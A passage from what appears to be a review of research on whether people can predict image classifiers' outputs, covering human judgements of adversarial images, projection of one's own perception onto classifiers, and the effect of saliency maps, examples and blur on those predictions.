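| All labels, guess the machine's | 48 | 2.1% | 88% | 79% | 10.1% |
| All labels, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 90% | 81% | 10.0% |
| Television static | 8 | 12.5% | 81% | 100% | 29.0% |
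| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1% | 89% | 73% | 16.0% |
| Noise in the corner of a photograph | 2 | 50% | 87% | 100% | 73.5% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 50% | 83% | 78% | 59.6% |

People scored 74% with two labels but only 10% with 48 on the same patterns, which suggests that they recognised a few patterns and had a vague idea about many of the others. Someone who could always narrow the 48 labels to about ten, and then guessed, would score 10% on the long list but about 90% with two labels, because they would usually have ruled out the random alternative. Someone who recognised 8% of the patterns outright and guessed blindly on the rest would also score 10% on the long list, but only 54% with two labels. The actual 74% is between these two scores. The comparison is rough, because different people did the two tasks and those with 48 labels may not have read them all.

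The results for individual patterns support the same conclusion. On three quarters of the patterns, the label people chose most often was not the network's, and the network's label ranked ninth in popularity on average. One pattern looked so much like a chain-link fence, the network's label for it, that most people chose that label.

### Which labels, and which pictures

If people mostly rule labels out, their success should depend on the alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each, so chance was 25%. When the three labels other than the network's were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another hundred people chose between labels that all suited the picture. For a pattern containing a bright orange curve, the choices were "volcano", which was the network's label, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement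 in this group fell to 28.5%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, with all thousand possible labels available.

The choice of picture mattered as much. The evolutionary algorithm had produced several patterns for each label, and the network was equally confident about them. Dujmović and colleagues asked a hundred people which pattern looked most like the object and which looked least like it, then tested new participants on both sets. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and significantly below chance on the second. For the label "tile roof", agreement was 75% on one pattern and about 17% on another, although the network classified both the same way. Someone who had seen only the first pattern would have greatly overestimated how well they could predict what the network calls a tile roof.

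*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a 2019 conference paper by the same researchers, also measured people's confidence. Participants were much less confident than the network, whose confidence averaged 99.6%. This is mildly encouraging, since people who know they are guessing are more likely to check.

Agreement can also disappear. For the 2020 paper, the researchers made their own static images to mislead AlexNet and a ResNet-18. People asked to pick which of three images the network had given a certain label did no better than chance, and no single image had agreement significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone's static images may have been easier because, as they noted, many contain a small object-like shape near the centre.

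The researchers then tested the idea that an image that misleads many networks must have features people can see too. They chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random, but they did worse than chance when the alternatives were well chosen. With the well-chosen alternatives, a randomly chosen person agreed with a randomly chosen network only about 10% of the time, although two networks agreed more than 90% of the time. This is a serious problem for the claim that networks agree because of features that people would also pick out. The problem is not quite as serious as it looks, because the researchers chose the alternatives with the help of people who had said what the images looked like to them, so the test offered participants the answers people would find most tempting.

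### Firestone's reply

Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* for the journal eLife, which published his comments with the paper. His main complaint was that the critics had attacked a claim he and Zhou had not made. He and Zhou had set out to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable", and average agreement was above chance in all their experiments, even by the critics' preferred measure. He compared the two measures to two ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet cannot be totally ineffective, however little each loses. He also argued that the blindfold calculation helped his case, because 88% is further from 45% than from the 50% that most readers would assume.

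He also said that the 48-label task was deliberately difficult, and that the competing labels were "double-dipping", because the critics had picked labels that looked right to them and then found that they looked right to other people. He accepted that people had performed at chance on the critics' own static images.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than this. Zhou and Firestone had called intuition a "surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines classify in their abstract, and had taken Experiment 2 as evidence against superficial matching. The critics also pointed out that the makers of the original images had said only that it was *possible* to produce unrecognisable images, and had noted that some became recognisable once the label was known.

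Firestone is right on the narrow point that people see something in many of these images. But someone deciding when to check a classifier needs to know how often their guess about its output is right, and average agreement is the better measure of that. By this measure, intuition is a fair guide when there are two quite different options, but a poor one when there are many options or the options are similar.

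Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, later made a more general case for offering people a choice. They argue that people often know more than they can report. For example, someone may be unable to predict the path of a ball released from a swinging string but still put a cup in the right place to catch it. Their own experiments used distorted voice commands that a speech recogniser recognised but listeners reportedly heard as noise. Listeners could sometimes finish a familiar phrase or solve a simple sum distorted in this way, even though they could not transcribe the words.

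The rules that participants wrote down in the blurring task may leave out things they noticed but could not put into words. This cannot explain their low accuracy, because every question in that task was a choice between two answers.

### From adversarial images to covered and blurred ones

Hardly any of these experiments used covered or blurred pictures. LaVAN's noise covered a patch of the picture, but the patch was in a corner and left the main object visible. It also gave the network something new to detect, whereas a grey square or a blur mostly removes evidence. The altered digits are a closer match in one respect, because the changes affected up to 14% of the pixels and often obscured important parts of the numeral. Agreement on those digits was only five points above chance, one of the weakest results in the table.

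Zhou and Firestone's participants also faced a different question. They knew from the start that the machine's answers were surprising ones, so they never had to predict whether a label would change. Suppose people see a photograph of a train with its front covered and are told that the model no longer returns "train". If asked whether it returned "bus" or "pretzel", nearly everyone would say "bus", and they would probably be right. They would need only to judge which of the two the picture resembles more. That judgement would not have told them beforehand whether the model would stop returning "train", because that depends partly on the model's original confidence, which the picture does not show.

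Intuition should therefore help people most in guessing which wrong label a classifier will give once it has lost the right one. It may also help them pick out pictures that are plainly hard, as Nartker and colleagues found with photographs. In the blurring task, people had to make a harder prediction, whether the classifier would keep a particular label after a particular blur. Good results on adversarial images are weak evidence that people will do this well.

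## The view that people assume the machine sees as they do

Zhou and Firestone's participants matched the machine's labels equally often whether they were guessing its answer or saying what they saw themselves. One explanation is that people use their own vision as a model of the machine's. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) called this habit of expecting an AI system to have the same kind of intelligence as a person cognitive anthropomorphism. Earlier research had found that people treat computers socially, much as they treat each other, and Mueller extended the idea from social behavior to thinking. He considers the expectation common but often wrong.

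His commentary compares image classifiers with more than fifty years of research on how people categorise things. Several of the findings he reviews resemble the rules that participants wrote down in the blurring task three years later.

| Rule in the blurring task | Finding about human vision |
|---|---|
| Key-part rule | People still recognise a partly covered object if its defining features are visible. |
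| Shape rule | People take in the overall shape before the details. |
| Edge rule | People find an object's edges and reconstruct its shape from them. |
| Context | Surroundings help people recognise an object, especially at a brief glance. |

Two other rules also fit this view. People lose sight of a train when something hides most of it, and blurring a picture of an empty track doesn't make them see a train. Only the similar-example rule depends on what the model did with other pictures, so a participant could have written nearly the whole list without seeing any of the model's outputs.

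But the participants had seen 32 solved pairs, and some of the rules may apply to both people and the network. Participants also noticed errors they were unlikely to make themselves, such as mistaking a car for a bus. A better test would use pictures that people recognise but classifiers do not.

### Seventeen ways to alter a picture of a tool

Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, applied 17 visual transforms to images of ten kinds of tool and tested people and six popular image classifiers on the results. None of the transforms substantially impaired people, whose few mistakes were mostly confusions about what a tool was for. Almost every transform impaired nearly every classifier, often severely. When asked how well they expected the classifiers to do, people gave predictions that followed human errors more closely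 than they followed the classifiers' actual performance.

Cognitive anthropomorphism predicts that expectations will match human performance, as they did here, but a belief that commercial software generally works could also explain the match. People made so few errors that any expectations matching their performance had to be high, and someone with that belief would have had high expectations without thinking about their own eyesight.

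The size of the mismatch also depends on what counts as an error. Mueller's laboratory had tested classifiers from Google, Amazon, IBM and others, some of which had learned categories at several levels, from specific to general. A common label for a noisy picture of a hammer was "product" or "metal". Mueller calls such labels clearly wrong, although they are true of a hammer. People usually prefer a middle level, such as "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needlenose pliers", and may expect a classifier to do the same. But many classifiers use a standard list of a thousand categories that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog and no plain "dog". If a patch over a dog's ears changes the label from one breed to another, a person would still call the animal a dog.

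*What the AI Saw* (2020), a poster by Linja, one of Mueller's co-authors, likewise describes classifiers as easily fooled by distortions that don't affect human recognition. These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so newer ones may fail much less often. Even then, training on transformed pictures reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

### Belief projection

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into testable predictions in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*. Psychologists have found that people often start from their own beliefs and preferences when guessing someone else's, and belief projection is the same habit applied to a classifier.

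Suppose a person must predict whether a network gave a photograph its true label or a wrong one, and always picks the label they would give themselves. They can then predict the network's errors only by making the same mistakes, so someone who recognises most objects will predict its correct answers far better than its errors. This gap should be wider for people who know the categories well, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

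| Categories | Person names the object correctly | Match when the network is right | Match when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, such as barn and flagpole | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar, such as Yorkshire terrier and silky terrier | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people online and analysed the answers of 631, excluding those who had rushed. Participants were told that a robot classified images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 photographs, they chose which of two labels they thought the robot would give, without feedback. The robot was a ResNet50 network with a modified final layer. It classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For those 100, the options were the true label and the network's wrong one.

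The table compares two real groups of participants with two imaginary ones. One real group saw only the photograph and the two labels. The other also saw saliency maps and four example pictures, which the researchers had selected to be helpful.

| Who predicts | Network right | Network wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who always predicts the true label | 100% | 0% | 33% |
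| 76 people without explanations | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| 66 people with maps and selected examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people did no better overall than chance. That result is weak evidence about daily use, because the network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs and participants couldn't have known this. The gap of more than 50 points between the first two columns is more informative, because it means that people usually predicted the true label even when the network had given the other one. Participants in Alqaraawi and colleagues' cat-and-horse study also overestimated their network.

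The prediction about familiarity held too. Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. Across all 631 participants, a one-unit rise in this familiarity score roughly tripled the odds of a match when the network was right and cut them by about 60% when it was wrong. These two effects are nearly reciprocal. Under pure projection, they would be exactly reciprocal if both sets of photographs were equally hard, because a person's odds of choosing the wrong label are the inverse of their odds of choosing the true one.

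However, neither result separates projection from trust in the machine. People who think the network is nearly always right still have to look at the picture to work out the right label. They will recognize a barn but may have to guess between two terriers, so their predictions will show the same pattern as those of people who assume the network sees as they do. Yang and colleagues also used the true label as a stand-in for what participants saw, without asking them to name the objects.

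Covered and blurred pictures could distinguish projection from trust in the network. People who can no longer make out the train would expect the network to miss it if they are projecting, but may expect it to find the train if they trust it. Many participants in the blurring task expected detections to vanish once the blur covered enough of the vehicle. This fits projection better than trust, although participants may have learned to expect this from the solved pairs.

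### Examples that correct the projection

The helpful examples came from a method called Bayesian teaching. The teacher in this method is an algorithm that chooses examples with a model of the learner in mind. For each photograph, it considered sets of four pictures, two from each category, and estimated whether someone who had seen only those four would choose the same label as the network:

probability of choosing the network's label = *f*₁ / (*f*₁ + *f*₂)

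Here *f*₁ measures how well the photograph fits the two examples from the category the network chose, and *f*₂ measures how well it fits the two from the other category. If *f*₁ is 0.09 and *f*₂ is 0.01, the probability is 0.9. A set counted as helpful if its probability was above 0.8. Other participants saw sets whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some were misleading.

Showing people examples made no significant difference on average, but the choice of examples mattered. Compared with the mixed sets, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds that a person would match the network when it was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, probably because people who don't know two breeds of terrier can learn the difference from the pictures.

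Saliency maps raised the odds of a match by about half when the network was wrong, but lowered them by about 40% when it was right. They also weakened the influence of familiarity. Yang and colleagues conclude that maps help people see the network as having judgements of its own, such as when a map highlights a weathervane rather than the barn beneath it. Some maps were copies of the photograph blurred everywhere except the important regions, and these worked about as well as coloured maps.

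Part of this improvement may simply be greater suspicion. People with maps and helpful examples predicted more errors, and this was bound to raise their score on a test in which two thirds of the answers were errors. The figures in the table make it possible to calculate what would happen with other proportions. If the network is right on a share *a* of the pictures, the explanations change overall agreement by

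(1 − *a*) × 11.4 − *a* × 6.4 percentage points

The result is zero when *a* is about 64%. For a network that is right 95% of the time, agreement would fall from about 83% to 77% if people did as well on everyday pictures as on these. Catching more errors may still be worth that drop when an unnoticed error is dangerous. The explanations also gave people some real insight, since their average accuracy, with the two kinds of photograph weighted equally, rose from 58.9% to 61.4%.

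Folke (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, reports similar benefits for unmodified photographs that mislead classifiers. Maps and examples each helped people catch errors, and maps helped more, but the benefits were not additive when people saw both.

### How a person might read a saliency map

If people start from their own view of a picture, a saliency map should change their prediction only when it differs from what they would have highlighted. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, expressed this as a mathematical model with four steps:

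1. The person expects the network to give the label that they would give.
2. For each possible label, they imagine which regions they would highlight to justify it.
3. They compare each imagined map with the map on the screen.
4. They shift their prediction towards the label whose imagined map is more similar.

The first step gives a starting probability for each label *c*, written P(*c*). The second and third give a similarity *s* for each label, between 0 and 1. If *e* is the map on the screen, *h* is the imagined map, and *i* runs over the pixels, then

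*s* = Σ *eᵢhᵢ* / (√Σ *eᵢ*² × √Σ *hᵢ*²)

This is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they do not overlap. The model then assumes that the probability of seeing map *e*, if the network had chosen label *c*, falls off exponentially as the maps become less similar:

p(*e* | *c*) = λ × exp(−λ(1 − *s*))

The number λ determines how strongly people respond to differences in similarity, and it is the only quantity that the researchers fitted to the data. The last step is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each label's starting probability by p(*e* | *c*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two labels, this simplifies to

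new odds = old odds × exp(λ(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

Given a photograph of a barn with a flagpole beside it, reduced to four regions, a person might think the network has a 70% chance of returning "barn" and a 30% chance of returning "flagpole".

| Region | Map on the screen | Imagined map for "flagpole" | Imagined map for "barn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Barn wall | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Barn roof | 0 | 0 | 1 |
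| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map on the screen has a similarity of 0.89 to the imagined flagpole map and 0.32 to the barn map. If λ is 3, a value chosen for this example, the odds of "flagpole" are multiplied by exp(3 × 0.58), or about 5.7. The odds rise from 0.43 to 2.4, which raises the probability of "flagpole" from 30% to 71%, and the person changes their prediction to "flagpole". If λ is 1, the probability rises only to 43%, and the person still predicts "barn".

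The researchers tested the model on 89 photographs, of which a ResNet50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of 41 people predicted the network's labels without maps, and the researchers used their answers as the starting probabilities. Another 46 people made the same predictions with maps. To estimate the imagined maps, the researchers asked two more groups to outline the regions that mattered, one group for the true label and one for the other label.

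People without maps predicted the true label 73% of the time. Their predictions matched the network's label on about 86% of the photographs it had labelled correctly and 33% of those it had mislabelled, almost the same figures as in the 2021 study. With maps, the figures were about 83% and 47%, respectively. The model predicted an average gain from maps of 12 points on the mislabelled photographs, close to the actual 14, although it contained no information about which labels were wrong. It also worked for the 33 photographs on which maps made people's predictions worse.

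Over all the photographs, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual agreement with the network. A high correlation was easy to reach because people usually predict the true label, so agreement is high when the network is right and low when it is wrong, whatever the map shows. Whether the network was right and whether people saw a map together explained 65% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. In a fairer test, the model beat one that uses only the starting probabilities and ignores the maps (*p* = 0.006). It also beat versions with a cruder measure of similarity or a less natural response to it. People therefore seem to compare the map with something like their own explanation.

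The study provides less evidence about the first step, because the starting probabilities came from people's predictions about the network. The researchers did not ask anybody to name the objects, so they could not check whether these predictions matched people's own labels. The imagined maps are also averages over different people. Of the 160 who had outlined the true objects, the researchers excluded the 95 whose outlines differed most from the rest, judging that they had probably not paid attention. The model therefore describes a typical viewer better than it describes any individual.

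About half of the network's errors in this study were on natural adversarial examples, the kind of photograph on which Nartker and colleagues found that people could anticipate machine errors. A difference in the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict. Nartker's participants knew they were looking for mistakes. Yang and colleagues offered the true label as an option and did not say which labels were mistakes, so people who assumed the network saw what they saw chose the true label. People supervising a classifier in daily use usually don't know which labels are mistakes either.

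### Where people and classifiers part

Projection causes no wrong predictions when the person and the classifier succeed and fail on the same pictures. If a person recognises the object in a share *h* of a set of pictures, the classifier recognises it in a share *m*, and the person expects the classifier to recognise exactly what they do, they can be right about at most 1 − |*h* − *m*| of the pictures. They reach that maximum only if their failures and the classifier's overlap as much as possible. The figures in this table are again invented.

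| Pictures | Person recognises | Classifier recognises | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Moderately blurred | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| Heavily blurred | 10% | 5% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, people who project their own perception onto the classifier predict its output well when a picture is clear or too degraded for either to recognize, and badly in between. The middle row is also the most dangerous, because the person can easily see the object and so has no reason to check the classifier's answer. If a classifier handled blur better than people do, they would underestimate it and check it more often than necessary. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 study, people without explanations predicted the network's correct answers best in the categories where it was most accurate, which suggests that people and the network find some of the same categories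 difficult.

People do not always assume that a classifier sees as they do. In Glasgow and colleagues' baseball study, people who saw no neighbouring pictures named about 98% of the photographs correctly. If they had expected the classifier to agree with them, they would have predicted about 13.8 of every 20 outputs correctly. They averaged 12.0 in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, so some of them must have expected errors on the wrong pictures. Unlike Yang's participants, they received feedback and could see that the classifier was often wrong. Someone who predicted errors at random, at the true rate of 30%, would have got about 11.6 right. Knowing that a classifier makes mistakes can therefore make a person's predictions worse if they don't know which pictures it will get wrong.

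*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) bears on the key-part rule. The researchers hid everything in a picture except selected regions, then had people and a ResNet classify what was left. Two saliency methods selected some of the regions, based on what mattered to the ResNet, and people and the network largely agreed about these. Regions selected by one method, GradCAM, were easy for both to classify in indoor scenes and landscapes but not in pictures of single objects, and the reverse was true of the other method. When people had selected the regions, either by hand or through their eye movements, human and machine performance diverged. A region that one person considers informative may therefore help another person and the network to very different degrees.

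People may also be wrong about which parts they use themselves. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which people ranked pieces of a scene by their importance for recognising it. They put the main object first and neglected the surroundings. A second group needed fewer pieces to recognise the scene when the pieces followed a network's ranking rather than people's, because the network's ranking included more of the surroundings. If this is typical, the key-part rule may describe what people believe about their own vision rather than how it works. But human attention can sometimes be a useful guide to a network. Rong and colleagues (2021) found that, with close-up photographs of similar birds, a network needed a smaller visible area when people's eye movements determined that area than when a saliency method did.

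Projection can also affect how people judge a mistake afterwards. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed people image sequences from railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. She placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. Some of the missed people were in plain sight, while others were hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. She expected participants to judge misses in plain sight more harshly, and the plausibility of a miss did influence their ratings. Judging a human lookout this way would be reasonable, but an auditor who judges a classifier this way may excuse a serious weakness with partly hidden people because the misses seem understandable.

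Mueller suggests dealing with the mismatch by changing the AI system, the person, or the way they interact. He uses blur as an example of changing the person. People can often make out a human figure in a blurred video without seeing any details, whereas blur can severely impair a classifier, and a user who has learned this will know when not to rely on the classifier. Instructions alone may not be enough, though. Müller told her participants that the system could only detect people and could not judge danger, yet how close people were to the tracks influenced the ratings more than any other factor.

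## The view that people need to be shown how the model behaves

On a third view, people's rules for predicting a classifier's outputs become accurate only after they have seen how it behaves. People can know that a classifier processes images differently than they do without knowing which pictures it will get wrong. Researchers have tested this view by showing people the classifier's answers on other pictures, maps of the regions that affected its answers, or its scores on copies of a picture with parts covered. Some of these aids help much more than others.

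### Saliency maps beside solved examples

In the cat-and-horse study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, all 64 participants saw examples of the network's classifications beside each test photograph. Half also saw saliency maps on the examples, but never on the test photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network's layers to the pixels. Half of the participants, assigned independently of the maps, saw bar charts of the network's ten highest scores.

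The researchers chose test photographs with middling scores. In pilot studies, people could hardly predict the output when the score was close to the threshold, and found it easy when the score was high. Each participant judged fourteen photographs and earned an extra 50 pence for every correct prediction.

People with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (*p* = 0.045). Over fourteen photographs, that is less than one extra correct prediction per person. The bar charts made no significant difference. Accuracy depended much more on what the network had done.

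| What the network did | Photographs | All participants | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79.4% | about 80% | about 79% |
| Reported an animal that was not there | 4 | 46.9% | 49.2% | about 45% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 36.7% | 43.8% | about 30% |
| All photographs | 14 | 57.9% | 60.7% | 55.1% |

Alqaraawi and colleagues give 46.9% and 36.7% in their results but 49.2% and 43.8% in their conclusion. They don't say which participants the second pair covers, but it is almost certainly those who saw maps. Combined with 79.4% for the animals the network found, the second pair gives an overall accuracy of 60.6%, close to the map group's score, while the first pair gives 57.9%, the average for all participants. The figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction, assuming this reading is correct.

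If the reading is right, the maps helped mainly with animals the network missed and barely changed predictions about those it found. People with maps expected the network to find about 80% of the animals it did find and 56% of those it missed, a gap of 23 points, compared with nine points for people without maps. But these results come from four photographs of each kind of error, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about separate outcomes.

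Participants were also too optimistic, expecting the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%. Even so, always predicting that the network would report the animal would have scored 71%, more than either group scored. This is because the test included no photographs on which the network correctly reported nothing, which participants could not have known.

Before each prediction, participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Some were features a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur, the outline or a saddle, and the rest were general properties such as background, colour and image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 54.6% of those named without maps and 83.9% of those named with maps. For horses, people with maps named legs, tail, belly and outline much more often than people without maps,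 and named background and colour less often.

The maps changed what people said about the network more than they improved predictions. One likely reason is that a map of a horse does not show how much the score would fall if the legs were hidden. The maps may also have distracted people from image quality, including blur and occlusion. When the network missed an animal in an example, the map usually highlighted very little, because it could not show what was missing.

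### Showing the score after parts disappear

Covering parts of a picture and displaying the new scores is a more direct way to show what covering does. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) did this with a VGG network in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for small sets of patches, called sufficient regions, that alone give the network at least 90% of its original confidence. A photograph can have several sufficient regions, so a single saliency map may leave out patches that would have been enough by themselves.

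Their aid, a structured attention graph, starts with up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. The graph shows copies of each region below it, each with one more patch removed, along with the network's confidence in each copy. It repeats this at each level, but doesn't extend below copies whose confidence is under 40%. This table shows the top two levels of an invented graph for a photograph of a train, with everything outside the listed patches blacked out.

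| Patches still visible | Confidence in "train" |
|---|---|
| **Front window, headlight, coupling** | 0.93 |
| Front window, headlight | 0.81 |
| Front window, coupling | 0.74 |
| Headlight, coupling | 0.22 |
| **Coach windows, roof line, rails** | 0.91 |
| Coach windows, roof line | 0.85 |
| Coach windows, rails | 0.60 |
| Roof line, rails | 0.45 |

Suppose a person has to choose between two new copies, one showing the headlight, the coupling and some grass, and the other showing the coach windows, the roof line and some sky. Someone who believes the front of the train matters most would choose the first. Based on the graph, the second is the better choice, unless the grass or the sky matters a great deal.

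Sixty engineering students answered ten questions of this kind, choosing the copy that the network was more likely to label as it had labelled the original. They answered each question first without help and then with an aid. One group used the graph, another used a single saliency map made with GradCAM, and the third used one made with I-GOS, a method that looks for the pixels whose removal lowers the score most. Shitole and colleagues describe the unaided scores as "fairly random". Students averaged 8.6 correct answers with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with GradCAM, when guessing would give 5.

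The graph also helped students judge their own answers. After each choice they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who used the graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who used a single map were about equally confident either way. People who know which of their predictions are less reliable can check those first.

Students could click on either copy to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. To test how much this helped, the researchers recruited forty more students and split them into two groups. One group had the graph without the highlighting, and the other had the highlighting with only the sufficient regions at the top. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version. Students who had the graph without highlighting still scored higher than those who had either kind of single map, so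 the scores for the smaller sets of patches were useful on their own.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the same team, reports that an earlier version of the graph did not improve people's performance, though they spent 140% more time with it than with no explanation. They spent much of that time matching the patches in the question to those in the graph. Highlighting cut response time by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%, but people still took about 70% longer than with an ordinary heat map.

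This is the largest benefit that any of these studies found, but the task suited the graph. According to the later account, the test used photographs with several sufficient regions, and a single map leaves out the most for such photographs. The graph also stayed on screen while students answered. The two copies in each question were new, but students could look up the network's confidence in similar copies of the same photograph, which is easier than working out a general rule.

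Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, used fewer altered copies and found a smaller benefit. Their model answered questions about photographs. The researchers removed part of a photograph and had a second network fill the gap with plausible background, so an object seemed to vanish without leaving a grey patch. People saw the model's answer to the original photograph and predicted whether the edit would change it. Some had first seen how the model answered when two other parts of the same photograph were removed. They were 67.0% accurate, compared with 61.3% for people who hadn't seen these examples. Both figures were adjusted so that people couldn't score well by always giving the more common answer.

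The examples helped least when the missing part was the one people had marked as most important to the question. Accuracy then rose by only three points, from 62.9% to 66.0%, compared with eight to ten points when the missing part was less important. Apparently, people could already judge the obvious cases, where the most important part was missing, fairly well from the picture alone.

### Choosing what to show

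In a second task, Alipour and colleagues asked people whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a different photograph. This better tests whether people had learned something general, because they could not look up a similar copy.

| Examples people saw first | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Two random photographs with random questions | 62.3% |
| Two altered copies, with the parts chosen from human markings | 63.8% |
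| Two altered copies, with the parts chosen from the model's attention | 60.0% |
| Two real photographs with different answers to the question | 64.9% |

Two random examples accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing them carefully added at most another 2.6 points, and using the model's own attention to choose which parts of the image to remove worked less well than random examples. This suggests that people first learn roughly how good the model is, which they can do from almost any examples.

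Seeing nearest neighbours also changed how people approached the task in Glasgow and colleagues' baseball study. People who saw them wrote more about the classifier and less about the details of the photograph. They were right more often than the others but slightly less confident, averaging 4.75 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale.

Saliency maps can help a lot when a classifier relies on something people would not expect. In one experiment, Colin and colleagues used an InceptionV1 network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three short training sessions, people who had studied GradCAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied the same photographs without maps. For leaves from two plant families, the figures were 86.3% with SmoothGrad maps and 78.6% without maps. For two species of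 fox, none of the six kinds of map made a significant difference.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted regions look alike in both categories, because a map does not show which property of a region matters. They measured this similarity and found that maps were less useful when it was greater. Standard tests of whether a map accurately reflects the network did not predict which maps would help people.

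On this account, maps should be quite useful for covered pictures, because they show whether a patch hides a region that matters. Yet single maps did not help the students in Shitole's graph study. The difference may be that the husky network used one kind of cue throughout, so people could learn it from a few photographs. The photographs in the graph study had several regions that were each enough for the network to classify them, and a person who sees a map of one region may not realise that the network could classify the photograph without it.

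Folke's results for natural adversarial examples also fit the idea that maps help most when the network uses something strange. In the study, 160 participants, forty for each combination of aids, predicted which of two labels a ResNet50 had chosen. The percentages below are calculated from the study's statistical model and apply to a typical participant and category.

| Aid | Network right | Ordinary photograph, network wrong | Natural adversarial example, network wrong |
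|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Four selected examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Maps helped people predict the network's errors more on the natural adversarial examples than on ordinary photographs. Every aid made people worse at predicting the network's correct answers. For ordinary photographs, maps lowered people's accuracy by less than three points when the network was right and raised it by about 16 when it was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy only if the network erred on more than about one photograph in seven. The examples shown as an aid lowered accuracy by about nine points when the network was right and raised it by fewer than five when it was wrong, so they would help overall only if the network was wrong more than about two thirds of the time.

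### When blur moves the map

All of this assumes the map describes the picture the person has to judge. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found that GradCAM maps change as a picture becomes more blurred (*Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*). The table shows this for one of their photographs, of a man with a fish. Blur is measured by the width of the averaging, and the last column compares each map with the map for the clear photograph. A value of 1 means the two have the same pattern, and a negative value means one tends to be bright where the other is dark.

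| Blur | Confidence in "fish" | Correlation with the clear photograph's map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.390 | −0.314 |
| 24 | 0.044 | −0.199 |
| 32 | 0.053 | 0.420 |

The network's confidence hardly changed at a blur of 8 but had fallen by about 60% of its original value at 16, so someone who had seen only the mildest blur would have underestimated the effect of the next step. At 16, the map for "fish" also highlighted the man instead of the fish. Across the tests, maps differed more from the originals as blur increased, while colour changes had a smaller effect.

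*Debiased-CAM* trained another network to produce maps for blurred pictures that resembled the maps for clear ones. This also made the network's labels more accurate on blurred pictures. In the paper's 2020 preprint, 32 people rated how well each map represented the label, from 1 to 10. For blurred pictures, the ordinary network's maps averaged between 3.05 and 4.98, and the retrained network's maps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21. The map made from the clear photograph scored 7.83.

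People said they rated a map by whether it highlighted the object in the label, included its important parts, left out the background and followed its shape. These criteria are much the same as the rules in the blurring task, and they describe what a person would have highlighted. The map that highlights the man does badly on them because the label is a fish, but it may accurately show how the network classified the blurred photograph. Someone who wants to know when the network will fail could learn more from that map than from one that meets the criteria.

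In a second experiment, the retrained network's maps helped people work out what a blurred picture showed and check the network's label. Neither experiment asked people to predict how the network would label a clear picture once it was blurred, so the results don't show that the maps would help with that.

### Which behaviour people can learn to predict

More recent work asks why people learn to predict some algorithms and not others. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that the complexity of an algorithm matters less than whether it follows an idea that people already have. They propose three conditions:

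- **Available:** the idea comes easily to mind.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as a single idea.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way.

One study tested this view with 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from social media. Each of 1,250 participants studied a list ranked by one algorithm, then practised predicting which of two posts that algorithm would rank higher, learning after each attempt whether they were right. They then made further predictions without feedback.

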